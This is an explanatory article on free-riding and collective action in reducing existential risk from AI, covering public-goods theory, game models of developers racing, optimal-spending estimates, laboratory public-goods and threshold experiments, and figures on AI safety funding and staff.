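# Collective action on existential risk: free-riding and voluntary contribution in AI safety

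## The free-rider problem and why safety from extinction is a shared good

Existential risks are threats that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Anyone who lowers such a risk lowers it for everybody, including people who paid nothing, so each person, company and government has a reason to leave the work and the cost to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), argues that reductions in existential risk are global public goods and that markets may therefore supply too little of them.

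Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction do not exist yet. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh observes that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them. Strictly speaking, they are not free riders, because they cannot contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes a similar distinction about climate change. Nations that persist over time face a free-rider problem among themselves, but individuals who pass the damage on to their descendants may be no worse off for doing so. But an AI catastrophe within the next few decades would also kill the people now making the decisions, so much of the economics below counts only people alive today.

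### Public goods, free riders and commons

Everyone can enjoy a public good whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Economists call the first property non-excludability and the second non-rivalry. Street lighting has both properties. A theatre performance is non-rival but excludable, because the theatre can turn people away at the door. Fish in the open sea are non-excludable but rival, because anyone can fish there but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. Safety from extinction is a public good because nobody can sell it to part of humanity and withhold it from the rest, and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's.

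A free rider enjoys a shared good while leaving its cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions that create the temptation:

- what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute;
- a member's own contribution probably costs more than it brings back to that member;
- one member's decision has little effect on what the others do.

A member can then reason that if the others produce the good, they will benefit without contributing, and if the others do not, their own contribution will not be enough to produce it. When enough members reason this way, the group ends up with none of the good, or with less than its members would gladly have contributed to produce.

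A contribution can mean giving up resources, as a volunteer soldier or a taxpayer does, or refraining from something, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. The encyclopedia calls these resource contribution and constraint, though "restraint" is a plainer word for the second. Vilfredo Pareto described the problem of restraint in 1916. If everybody refrains from some act, everybody benefits, but a single person who does it anyway gains far more than he loses as a member of the community. In AI, paying for safety research is a resource contribution, and declining to build or release a dangerous model is restraint.

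Problems of restraint are often commons problems too. In the "tragedy of the commons", which Garrett Hardin described in 1968, everyone has free access to a common resource and unrestricted use destroys it. AI risk fits the pattern if the world can survive only so much reckless development, because each developer that takes a risk then reduces the remaining safety margin. One classic remedy is to restrict access, which in AI would mean limiting who may build it. Restricting access doesn't help fund research, because extra users of a result do no harm and the difficulty is getting anyone to pay.

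### How much to provide, and who would pay

Paul Samuelson gave such goods their mathematical definition in 1954 and derived the conditions for producing the right amount. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the rule in its usual form. Provided that taxes do not distort the economy, supply is efficient only where the amounts of private consumption that all individuals would give up for a little more of the public good add up to its marginal cost:

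MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the first person's marginal benefit, MBₙ the last person's, and MC the cost of one more unit. A selfish buyer counts only his or her own marginal benefit and so stops buying much sooner.

A hypothetical programme shows how far a donation's benefit to everyone can exceed its benefit to the donor. Suppose that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand, and that each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million. The programme is worth $100 to each person and $800 billion in total. If one person gives $1,000, a millionth of the cost, and this achieves a millionth of the effect, the donor's own chance of dying falls by one in ten billion, which is worth $0.0001. The same gift is worth $800,000 to everyone together. Under Samuelson's rule, the world should keep spending until the last dollar returns only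 one dollar in total benefit, and at this point each dollar returns $800.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of the problem, explained that free-riding gets worse as a group grows, because each member gets less of the benefit of contributing and shirking becomes harder to notice. David Hume had made a similar point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project fails without him, but a thousand people cannot, since each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Olson's solution was selective incentives, which are rewards given only to those who contribute or penalties imposed only on those who do not. A trade union, for example, can offer its members cheaper insurance.

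Some groups need no such device because at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. Olson called these groups privileged, and humanity is one in the $1 billion example. A country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, gains $34 billion from the programme and would fund it alone. So would any country with more than ten million inhabitants. A company probably would not, because even if it is worth $1 trillion and extinction would wipe out all of that, the programme adds only $100 million to its expected value, a tenth of the programme's cost.

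A privileged group can still spend too little on safety. The country of 340 million stops spending when an extra dollar would return only a dollar to its own citizens. Because they are about 4% of the world's people, that dollar would return more than $23 to the world as a whole.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990) and later work, Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had overcome the free-rider problem and managed shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. The conditions she identified include reliable information about costs and benefits, communication among members, concern for one's reputation as a trustworthy partner, and informal monitoring and punishment. Small groups with a strong common identity meet these conditions more easily. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are at least few enough to watch and talk to one another,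 but the billions of people they put at risk have no comparable way to organise.

### What the argument assumes

The prediction that an individual gives nothing depends on the giver being strictly selfish. Someone who cares about a stranger's life 1/800th as much as their own breaks even on the $1,000 gift. A strictly selfish giver would have to value their own life at $10 trillion to break even.

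The free-rider problem also depends on each party having a small stake, and some people who write about existential risk object to the comparison with a commons on this point. A herder who takes cattle off an overgrazed pasture gains almost nothing, because the other herders' cattle eat the grass. But an actor who prevents extinction single-handedly also survives, and survival may be worth far more than the actor spent. The objection seems right for large countries, as long as money can solve the problem. It fails for individuals, because their benefit must be multiplied by the chance that their contribution makes the difference, which reduces $1,000 to $0.0001. It also doesn't apply to restraint, because although a large country can fund research for the whole world, if it alone stops building dangerous AI, the risk from everyone else's AI remains.

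The remaining assumption is that a contribution leaves other people's choices unchanged. Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Even so, a selfish individual would need enormous influence to recover a $1,000 gift, which would have to bring about $10 billion of spending at the same rate of return. Influence matters much more for medium-sized contributors. A country of six million gains $600 million from the programme and will not pay $1 billion for it, but it would pay half if its offer persuaded a similar country to pay the other half.

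### Three games with different remedies

Game theorists describe these situations by ranking the outcomes for each party. Here the parties are two AI developers, A and B, and each can hold back or race. In the tables below, 4 is a developer's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's ranking comes first in each cell.

The prisoner's dilemma is the structure that writers most often associate with free riding:

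| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Promises do not help, because each developer would break its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine for racing, a reward for restraint, or the prospect of future dealings in which each can punish the other.

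In an assurance game each party prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is now the best outcome for both sides, so neither would want to race if it knew the other was holding back. They may still race out of mistrust, because holding back alone is the worst outcome. Inspections, public commitments and visible first steps can be enough to prevent this without any penalty, because they give each side evidence that the other is holding back.

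Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face:

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both developers fare worst if both race, so a developer that is sure its rival will race prefers to yield. Each therefore has a reason to look unwilling to yield, and disaster follows if both succeed. The developers need a rule for who yields, or a way to share the losses from yielding. Learning more about its rival's resolve can leave a developer worse off, because it then has to yield.

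Chicken also describes two countries that could each afford the $1 billion programme. If both have 340 million people, a country nets $34 billion when the other pays, $33.5 billion when they split the cost, $33 billion when it pays alone and nothing when neither pays. Each would pay rather than go without, but would prefer that the other paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes chicken as a collective action problem but not a free-rider problem, although each country here is plainly tempted to free-ride.

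The game AI companies are playing depends on what they believe. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, sees it as a prisoner's dilemma. In an interview that Gilson (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school, he describes each laboratory as reasoning that whatever happens will happen even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than its competitors, so it should stay in the race. A developer that feared racing together more than losing would be playing chicken, and one that would rather slow down together than win would be playing an assurance game. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, mainly distinguishes cases where individual and collective interests diverge from cases where they converge, and describes the second kind as easier. It lists regulation, markets and self-organisation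 as the main remedies, but says that no single one is likely to cover the whole range of AI problems.

### Summation, best-shot and weakest-link goods

Shared goods also differ in how individual efforts combine. A summation good depends on the total of all efforts, a best-shot good on the single best effort, and a weakest-link good on the poorest. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues find all three within AI safety. They treat the joint development of safety standards as a summation good, a breakthrough in verification methods as a best-shot good, and basic monitoring in every country that builds or deploys AI as a weakest-link good, much like disease surveillance.

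Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is mostly a best-shot good, because once one laboratory publishes a reliable method, a second discovery adds little. Progress toward that method looks more like a summation good, since many small results contribute to it. With a best-shot good, each capable party may wait for another to go first, as in the game of chicken, but a single rich or public-spirited funder can end the wait by funding the work. Adoption, however, is a weakest-link good, because a method protects the world only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it.

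Security against theft is close to a pure weakest-link good when several companies hold equally dangerous models, since a thief needs only one. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing a model from each of four companies and a 20% chance at a fifth. The chance of at least one theft is about 23%. If the four careful companies eliminated their own risk, that chance would fall only to 20%, but halving the risk at the fifth would bring it below 14%. The careful companies would therefore reduce the overall risk more by helping the fifth than by improving their own defences. When several companies are weak, each has a reason to improve only if it expects the rest to do the same, which makes the problem an assurance game.

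How much one developer's restraint helps depends on how the risk arises. If every advanced system adds its own small risk, each abstention helps a little, just as leaving each tonne of carbon in the ground does. If one sufficiently powerful system would be fatal whoever built it, the least cautious developer determines the outcome, and restraint by all the others can at most delay it. Delay is useful if someone spends the time on safety research, so the value of restraint and the value of contributing resources can depend on each other.

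### Whether AI safety is really a public good

Blomquist and colleagues give several reasons to treat AI safety as a global public good. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefit, so markets are likely to provide too little safety. Research results tend to spread through the field even when patents or secrecy delay them. Governments can use this framing to argue for public funding and international coordination. More hopefully, it also suggests that great powers might act as a privileged group and supply safety for their own sake, though Blomquist and colleagues add that powers acting separately may also provoke each other into racing.

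They also give reasons against the label. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may find it easier to escape blame. Safety research is also often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Tools for seeing how a model works, for example, can improve oversight but also help build a more powerful model. A government may therefore treat a safety result as a strategic asset and keep it secret. Firms that expect to have to give their results away may invest less in producing them. Poorer countries have also seen rich ones use the language of global goods in climate negotiations to ask for uniform sacrifices over a problem that rich countries mostly caused.

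Distinguishing the end from the means resolves much of the disagreement. Computing power, researchers' time and some of the methods are excludable, and the first two are also rival, but the absence of a catastrophe is neither excludable nor rival. The paper's definition of AI safety is also broad, ranging from biased decisions to threats to human agency, and a company can earn a return by selling reliability or privacy to its customers. It can't earn that return by preventing extinction, because its customers get no more protection than anyone else.

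### What a society would spend out of self-interest

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how large the total effort should be. He models a single representative person who faces a one-time risk of extinction some years ahead and divides income between consumption and reducing that risk. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three quantities: the percentage fall in the risk from a 1% rise in spending, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or some 180 years of average consumption. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for the first quantity and 1% for the risk, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, so safety spending should equal 1.8% of consumption.

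The full model assumes a baseline risk of 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years if future generations are given no weight, and 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present one is counted. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average optimal spending is 8.1%. It is at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, typically because the risk is tiny or the spending ineffective. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson.

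The larger percentages deserve some caution. Jones values removing all the removable risk in his baseline at about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns roughly 40 cents, and a selfish society would spend nothing. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar returns about $2. The selfish case for heavy spending therefore seems to require a risk of more than about 2%, or research that works better than it does in the baseline.

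The same caution applies to the $1 billion programme. At Jones's baseline rate, $1 billion of American spending would cut the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, and the example assumed a reduction roughly 900 times as large. A country would pay for the programme alone at the example's rate but might well refuse at Jones's. Nobody knows the true rate, though the first projects in a neglected field could plausibly reduce risk by far more per dollar than an average over trillions of dollars of spending.

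Jones models a single representative person, who has nobody to free-ride on. Actual governments share the benefit of safety with the rest of the world, and AI companies capture even less of it. Jones notes that these companies' actions impose huge costs on others, and raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to pay for safety research.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, extends this kind of reasoning from spending money to holding back development. In their baseline, a benevolent planner who expects transformative AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year should still develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. They put present spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of GDP and call the underinvestment "colossal". Their threshold assumes the planner can halt development everywhere. A developer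 that stops alone gives up its profits, while the risk from its rivals remains.

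## Laboratory experiments on who contributes

Economists use the public goods game to study free riding. Each volunteer receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. Everyone then gets the same payment from the pot, including those who put nothing in, and exchanges their tokens for cash at the end.

A common version has four players with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who gives g tokens ends the round with

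20 − g + 0.4 × (all the tokens in the pot)

A player who gives one token gets back only 0.4, but the four players together receive 1.6. The table shows the results when each player gives everything or nothing.

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player finishes with 12 more tokens by keeping everything than by contributing everything, whatever the others do. But if all four keep everything, they finish with 20 each, whereas they would have had 32 each if all had contributed everything. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Repeating it a fixed number of times doesn't change what selfish players should do. They have no reason to contribute in the last round, so contributing in the round before can't persuade others to contribute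 later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### How much people give, and why giving declines

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 public goods experiments in which players contributed 40–60% of their tokens in the first rounds. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing and many of the rest contributed very little.

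*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) proposes that players' contributions depend on what others give, an alternative to the explanation that players may have needed time to understand the game. In the experiment, 44 students in Zurich played the four-person game once, after each had correctly answered ten questions about how it worked. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, one randomly chosen player's table determined what that player gave, so the answers could cost real money. Because there were no later rounds, nobody could gain from a good reputation.

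Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators. Thirteen, or about 30%, gave nothing however much the others gave. Another six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. With so few students, the true share of conditional cooperators in such a population could be from about 35% to 65%.

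This mix is enough to produce the decline even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose three members of a group of four each give the average of what the others gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third, 3.0 in the fourth and about a quarter of a token by the tenth. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively explain the decline this way, and conclude that free riding will be widespread among anonymous players even when most are conditional cooperators.

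A selfish player in the experiment would not have gained by leading by example either. An extra token from one player raises the average of the first three by a third of a token, so even someone who matches that average exactly adds only a third of a token. The leader therefore gets back only 0.53 tokens for the extra token contributed.

### Warm glow and caring about the result

In papers of 1989 and 1990, the economist James Andreoni proposed that people may also give because they get a "warm glow", a private satisfaction from the act of giving. Someone who cares only that the shared good exists does not mind who pays for it. If a foundation unexpectedly covers a laboratory's whole budget, this donor keeps the money or gives it to something else. A warm-glow giver may still want to donate, because the foundation's gift does not give them the satisfaction of giving.

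Warm glow is much like one of Olson's selective incentives, since only contributors receive it. It also doesn't shrink as the group grows, so it can explain gifts to causes in which one person's money makes almost no difference. But a person who gives for the glow may have little reason to check whether the gift achieves anything.

Neither altruism nor warm glow explains conditional cooperation. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that in the standard game, both motives predict that a player will give the same amount however much the others give. Each token contributed gives the other three players 1.2 tokens in total, regardless of what is already in the pot, so an altruist has no more reason to give when others are generous. Conditional cooperators also seem to care about fairness, or at least to dislike being the only one who contributes. When contributions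 start to fall, they cut back, while warm-glow givers carry on.

### Paying to punish free riders

In the standard game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. Fehr and Gächter let players punish the free rider directly. Their 112 students played ten rounds of the four-person game without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each group member had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Taking away 10% of a player's earnings for the round cost one token, and taking away all of them cost 30.

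Selfish players would never pay for this in the last round, and by the same backward reasoning they would never pay in earlier rounds. If everyone were selfish, the option to punish should have made no difference to giving. The actual average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
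|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the others. In the fixed groups, players who were punished for giving less than everything gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

Punishment also reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the target. At first, players earned less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups began to earn more with punishment in the fourth round, but the reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, the gain was roughly 20% in the fixed groups and 10% in the reshuffled ones.

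In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested how far such results generalise. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. They tested 360 combinations, half with punishment and half without.

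Punishment again raised contributions, as Fehr and Gächter had found, but the effect was much smaller because people already gave a lot without it. Average giving rose from 73% to 80% of the tokens in the first wave of experiments and from 74% to 82% in the second. Their finding about earnings did not hold in general. On a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes fully, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second wave, they fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and this drop could be due to chance.

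Individual games differed widely from these averages. In the first wave, the effect of punishment on earnings ranged from a 44% loss in one game to a 43% gain in another. Those extremes probably exaggerate the true range, since Alsobay and colleagues attribute only about a third of the variation to real differences between the games. Still, a statistical model they fitted to the first wave predicted much of the outcome of the second. None of the 553 people who attempted the same predictions did better than the model, and the 53 academics among them did no better than the laypeople.

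Communication between players mattered most, more than three times as much as any other feature. Punishment worked better in longer games, but only when players could talk. The cost of punishing, which earlier researchers had studied closely, made almost no difference. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects of its members and avoid arbitrary or vengeful punishment. Talking may also help a group share the cost of punishment, which is itself a public good because everyone benefits when one player pays to discipline a free rider.

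Some of the games were also closer to restraint than to contributing resources, because the tokens started in the pot and players decided how many to take for themselves. The payoffs were the same as in the usual game. Starting the tokens in the pot made punishment more effective than in the usual game when players could withdraw any number, but less effective when they had to withdraw all or none. Decisions about whether to release an AI model often resemble the all-or-nothing case. But the reversal surprised Alsobay and colleagues, and it seems a weak basis for predicting how companies would behave.

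### Groups that lose their savings if they miss a target

In all of these games, each additional contribution increases the group's return. Preventing a catastrophe may instead require a minimum total effort, with anything less achieving nothing. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports on a game with this structure. Six players received €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

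Most groups in the original experiment missed the target, and even at a 90% risk only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which describes a later rerun of the 90% version.

The failures at lower risks are weaker evidence of free riding than they seem. If each player contributes a fair share of €20 and the group reaches the target, each is certain to keep €20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At 10%, the group therefore does better on average by contributing nothing. The failures at 90% are more troubling, because about half the groups fell short even though cooperating would have left each player with five times as much on average as contributing nothing.

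Communication seems to help here too. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a similar game in Australia, with dollars instead of euros. If a group missed the $120 target, its players were certain to lose 90% of what they had left, so the expected loss was the same as in Milinski's 90% version. But before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Neither was binding, yet nine of ten groups reached the target. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the pledges may not fully explain the result.

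Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the rules made three players rich and three poor. The rich continued to give much less than the poor when players could not make pledges. Far more groups succeeded when players could make them, because the rich could then signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that talking helped cooperative players to keep giving after their group had fallen behind, but left genuine free riders unmoved.

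### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, removed that knowledge in some versions of a ten-player game. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. A fair share was therefore ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6. The players first exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges, then bought their chips once.

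Some groups were uncertain about the size of the loss, and others about the location of the threshold. A spinning wheel determined the unknown amounts after the players had chosen.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

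When the threshold is known and the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips, it needs every chip. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and causes a loss of €15. Holding back would still lose money if the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, so uncertainty about the loss does little harm to cooperation. The players are in an assurance game, but one person can still ruin their cooperation. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold and loss, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

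When the threshold is uncertain, any one chip is unlikely to be decisive. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the ordinary return of €0.05, the player gets back €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. All ten players together gain €2 from each chip, so the group should buy 200 and remove the danger completely, but the buyer loses money, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma again. In the groups where only the threshold was uncertain, players on average proposed that the group buy 166 chips, pledged 158 between them and bought 77.

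The same arithmetic shows how precisely the players must know the threshold. If the threshold lies in a range 20 chips wide, each chip in that range returns €0.80 to its buyer, which is still less than it costs. If the range is 10 chips wide, each chip returns €1.55, which is more than it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply near the dividing line that theory predicts. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, no group avoided the loss when the range was 140 to 160, but 40% of groups did when it was 145 to 155.

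Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, calculates that treaties can easily coordinate countries around a known threshold when avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. When the net benefit is smaller, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts in emissions.

Hurlstone and colleagues confirmed that uncertainty about the threshold lowers the success rate, but their results are more encouraging about how people behave. Some of their groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Only 30% of the uncertain groups gave as much as $120, compared with 90% of the groups that knew the target, but the average total fell only from $119 to $101. Complete safety would have cost $240, all the money the players had, and the total that maximised the group's expected earnings was about $107. Selfish players should have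 given about $11. On average, the uncertain groups came close to what was best for them collectively, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups bought fewer than half the chips they should have. Hurlstone's players could watch one another's contributions over ten rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

Better information halfway through the game had mixed effects. When players learned before the sixth round that the threshold was between $108 and $132, seven of ten groups reached $120, but with so few groups, the improvement over 30% could be due to chance. Learning that it was between $84 and $156 raised the share only to 40%. Even with the narrower range, just two groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although that was only $22 of each player's $40.

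Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science can locate the climate threshold precisely enough, and recommend changing the incentives in other ways. For example, trade restrictions against countries outside a treaty can make joining worthwhile for any country that expects the others to join.

### How far the results apply to existential risk

The laboratory groups are closer in size to the set of frontier developers, or of governments able to restrain them, than to humanity as a whole. A player in the standard game gets back 40% of each contribution, and even the least favourable of Alsobay's games returned 6%, whereas the donor of $1,000 in the earlier example of a safety programme gets back one ten-millionth of the gift. Laboratory results therefore provide little evidence about whether billions of people would pay for safety, but they may provide some about a handful of organisations. However,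 those organisations answer to investors or voters, unlike students playing with an experimenter's money.

The stakes are also tiny. Fischbacher's students earned about $21 on average and Fehr and Gächter's about $32. Higher stakes could strengthen or weaken cooperation. In the threshold games, a larger loss makes each player more willing to pay, so the prospect of extinction should encourage contributions when one party's contribution has a real chance of deciding the outcome. But restraint would also cost an AI company far more than €6, and a leader who thinks the danger is remote may focus mainly on that cost.

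Groups recover the losses from punishment through better behaviour in later rounds, and Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups needed nearly all ten rounds to benefit. If the dangerous period in AI development is short, the parties might suffer the losses from disputes and sanctions without having time to benefit from better behaviour. Nobody can punish anyone after an extinction, and the games of Milinski and Hurlstone are more realistic in this respect because players make many contributions before one final outcome.

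The largest difference between these experiments and AI development is probably that players know the rules. They can count every contribution, they know that a threshold exists, and even in the uncertain versions they know its possible range. AI developers cannot easily measure one another's safety efforts, and they disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments in which players didn't know the odds of different thresholds. Some found that groups did worse than when they knew the odds, while others found no significant difference. The threshold experiments may therefore understate how hard it is for AI developers to cooperate, though it isn't clear by how much.

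Experimenters also decide who plays with whom. Outside the laboratory, people can choose which causes to join, and a small field may attract an unusually large share of people who contribute regardless of what others do. The 30% share of free riders among Zurich students therefore doesn't imply a similar share among people who volunteer for a cause.

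## Researchers, donors and employees who contribute to AI safety

Few people work on AI safety or fund it, and those who do chose the cause themselves. By one public count, organisations in the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, such as testing models or studying their internal workings, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

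The true total is probably higher than 1,100, because the count leaves out several Chinese institutes and many academics who work on safety but don't call it that. However, it overcounts people at a few broad research centres. For example, it includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre, but a member of the centre's staff guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI.

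Philanthropists pay for much of this work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which a small online grant platform maintains, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what they expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November 2026. The rows add up as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
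| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The figures for 2026 are much less certain. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. By the autumn, its public lists showed only about $287 million of relevant grants for the year, although they omitted at least one grant of $160 million. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another.

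Even the larger total is tiny compared with investment in AI. According to Stanford University's AI Index, corporate investment in AI was $252 billion in 2024, about 450 times what these funders gave to safety the following year. The optimal spending in most runs of Jones's model, 1% of American GDP, is about 170 times the 2026 total. Neither comparison includes AI companies' own spending on safety.

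Money seems to be growing faster than the number of people able to use it. In September 2026, Coefficient invited founders to start new safety organisations and offered them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. But small applicants still struggle to get funding. That year, a programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 projects.

### Many researchers want more safety work

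In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that about 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, compared with 49% in a 2016 survey. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

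That response rate implies that the survey went to roughly 18,500 people. If all 600 technical safety researchers were among them, they would make up about 3% of the group. Some of the gap between 70% and 3% is probably free riding, since changing fields can take years, while ticking a box takes no effort.

The gap exaggerates the problem, though, because a researcher can sensibly want more safety work and also think that someone else is better suited to do it. If the replies are representative, about 13,000 of the 18,500 want more safety work, and doubling the technical field would require fewer than 5% of them to switch. But each of them can assume that others will be the ones to switch.

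### Why people contribute

Motives are hard to observe, and people tend to describe their own favourably. But different motives lead to different behaviour, some of which can be observed.

Concern for others best explains large gifts that bring the giver no product or profit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is providing $29 million. Warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving itself, may also play a part, but it would not explain why the fund uses 12 part-time evaluators to compare applications.

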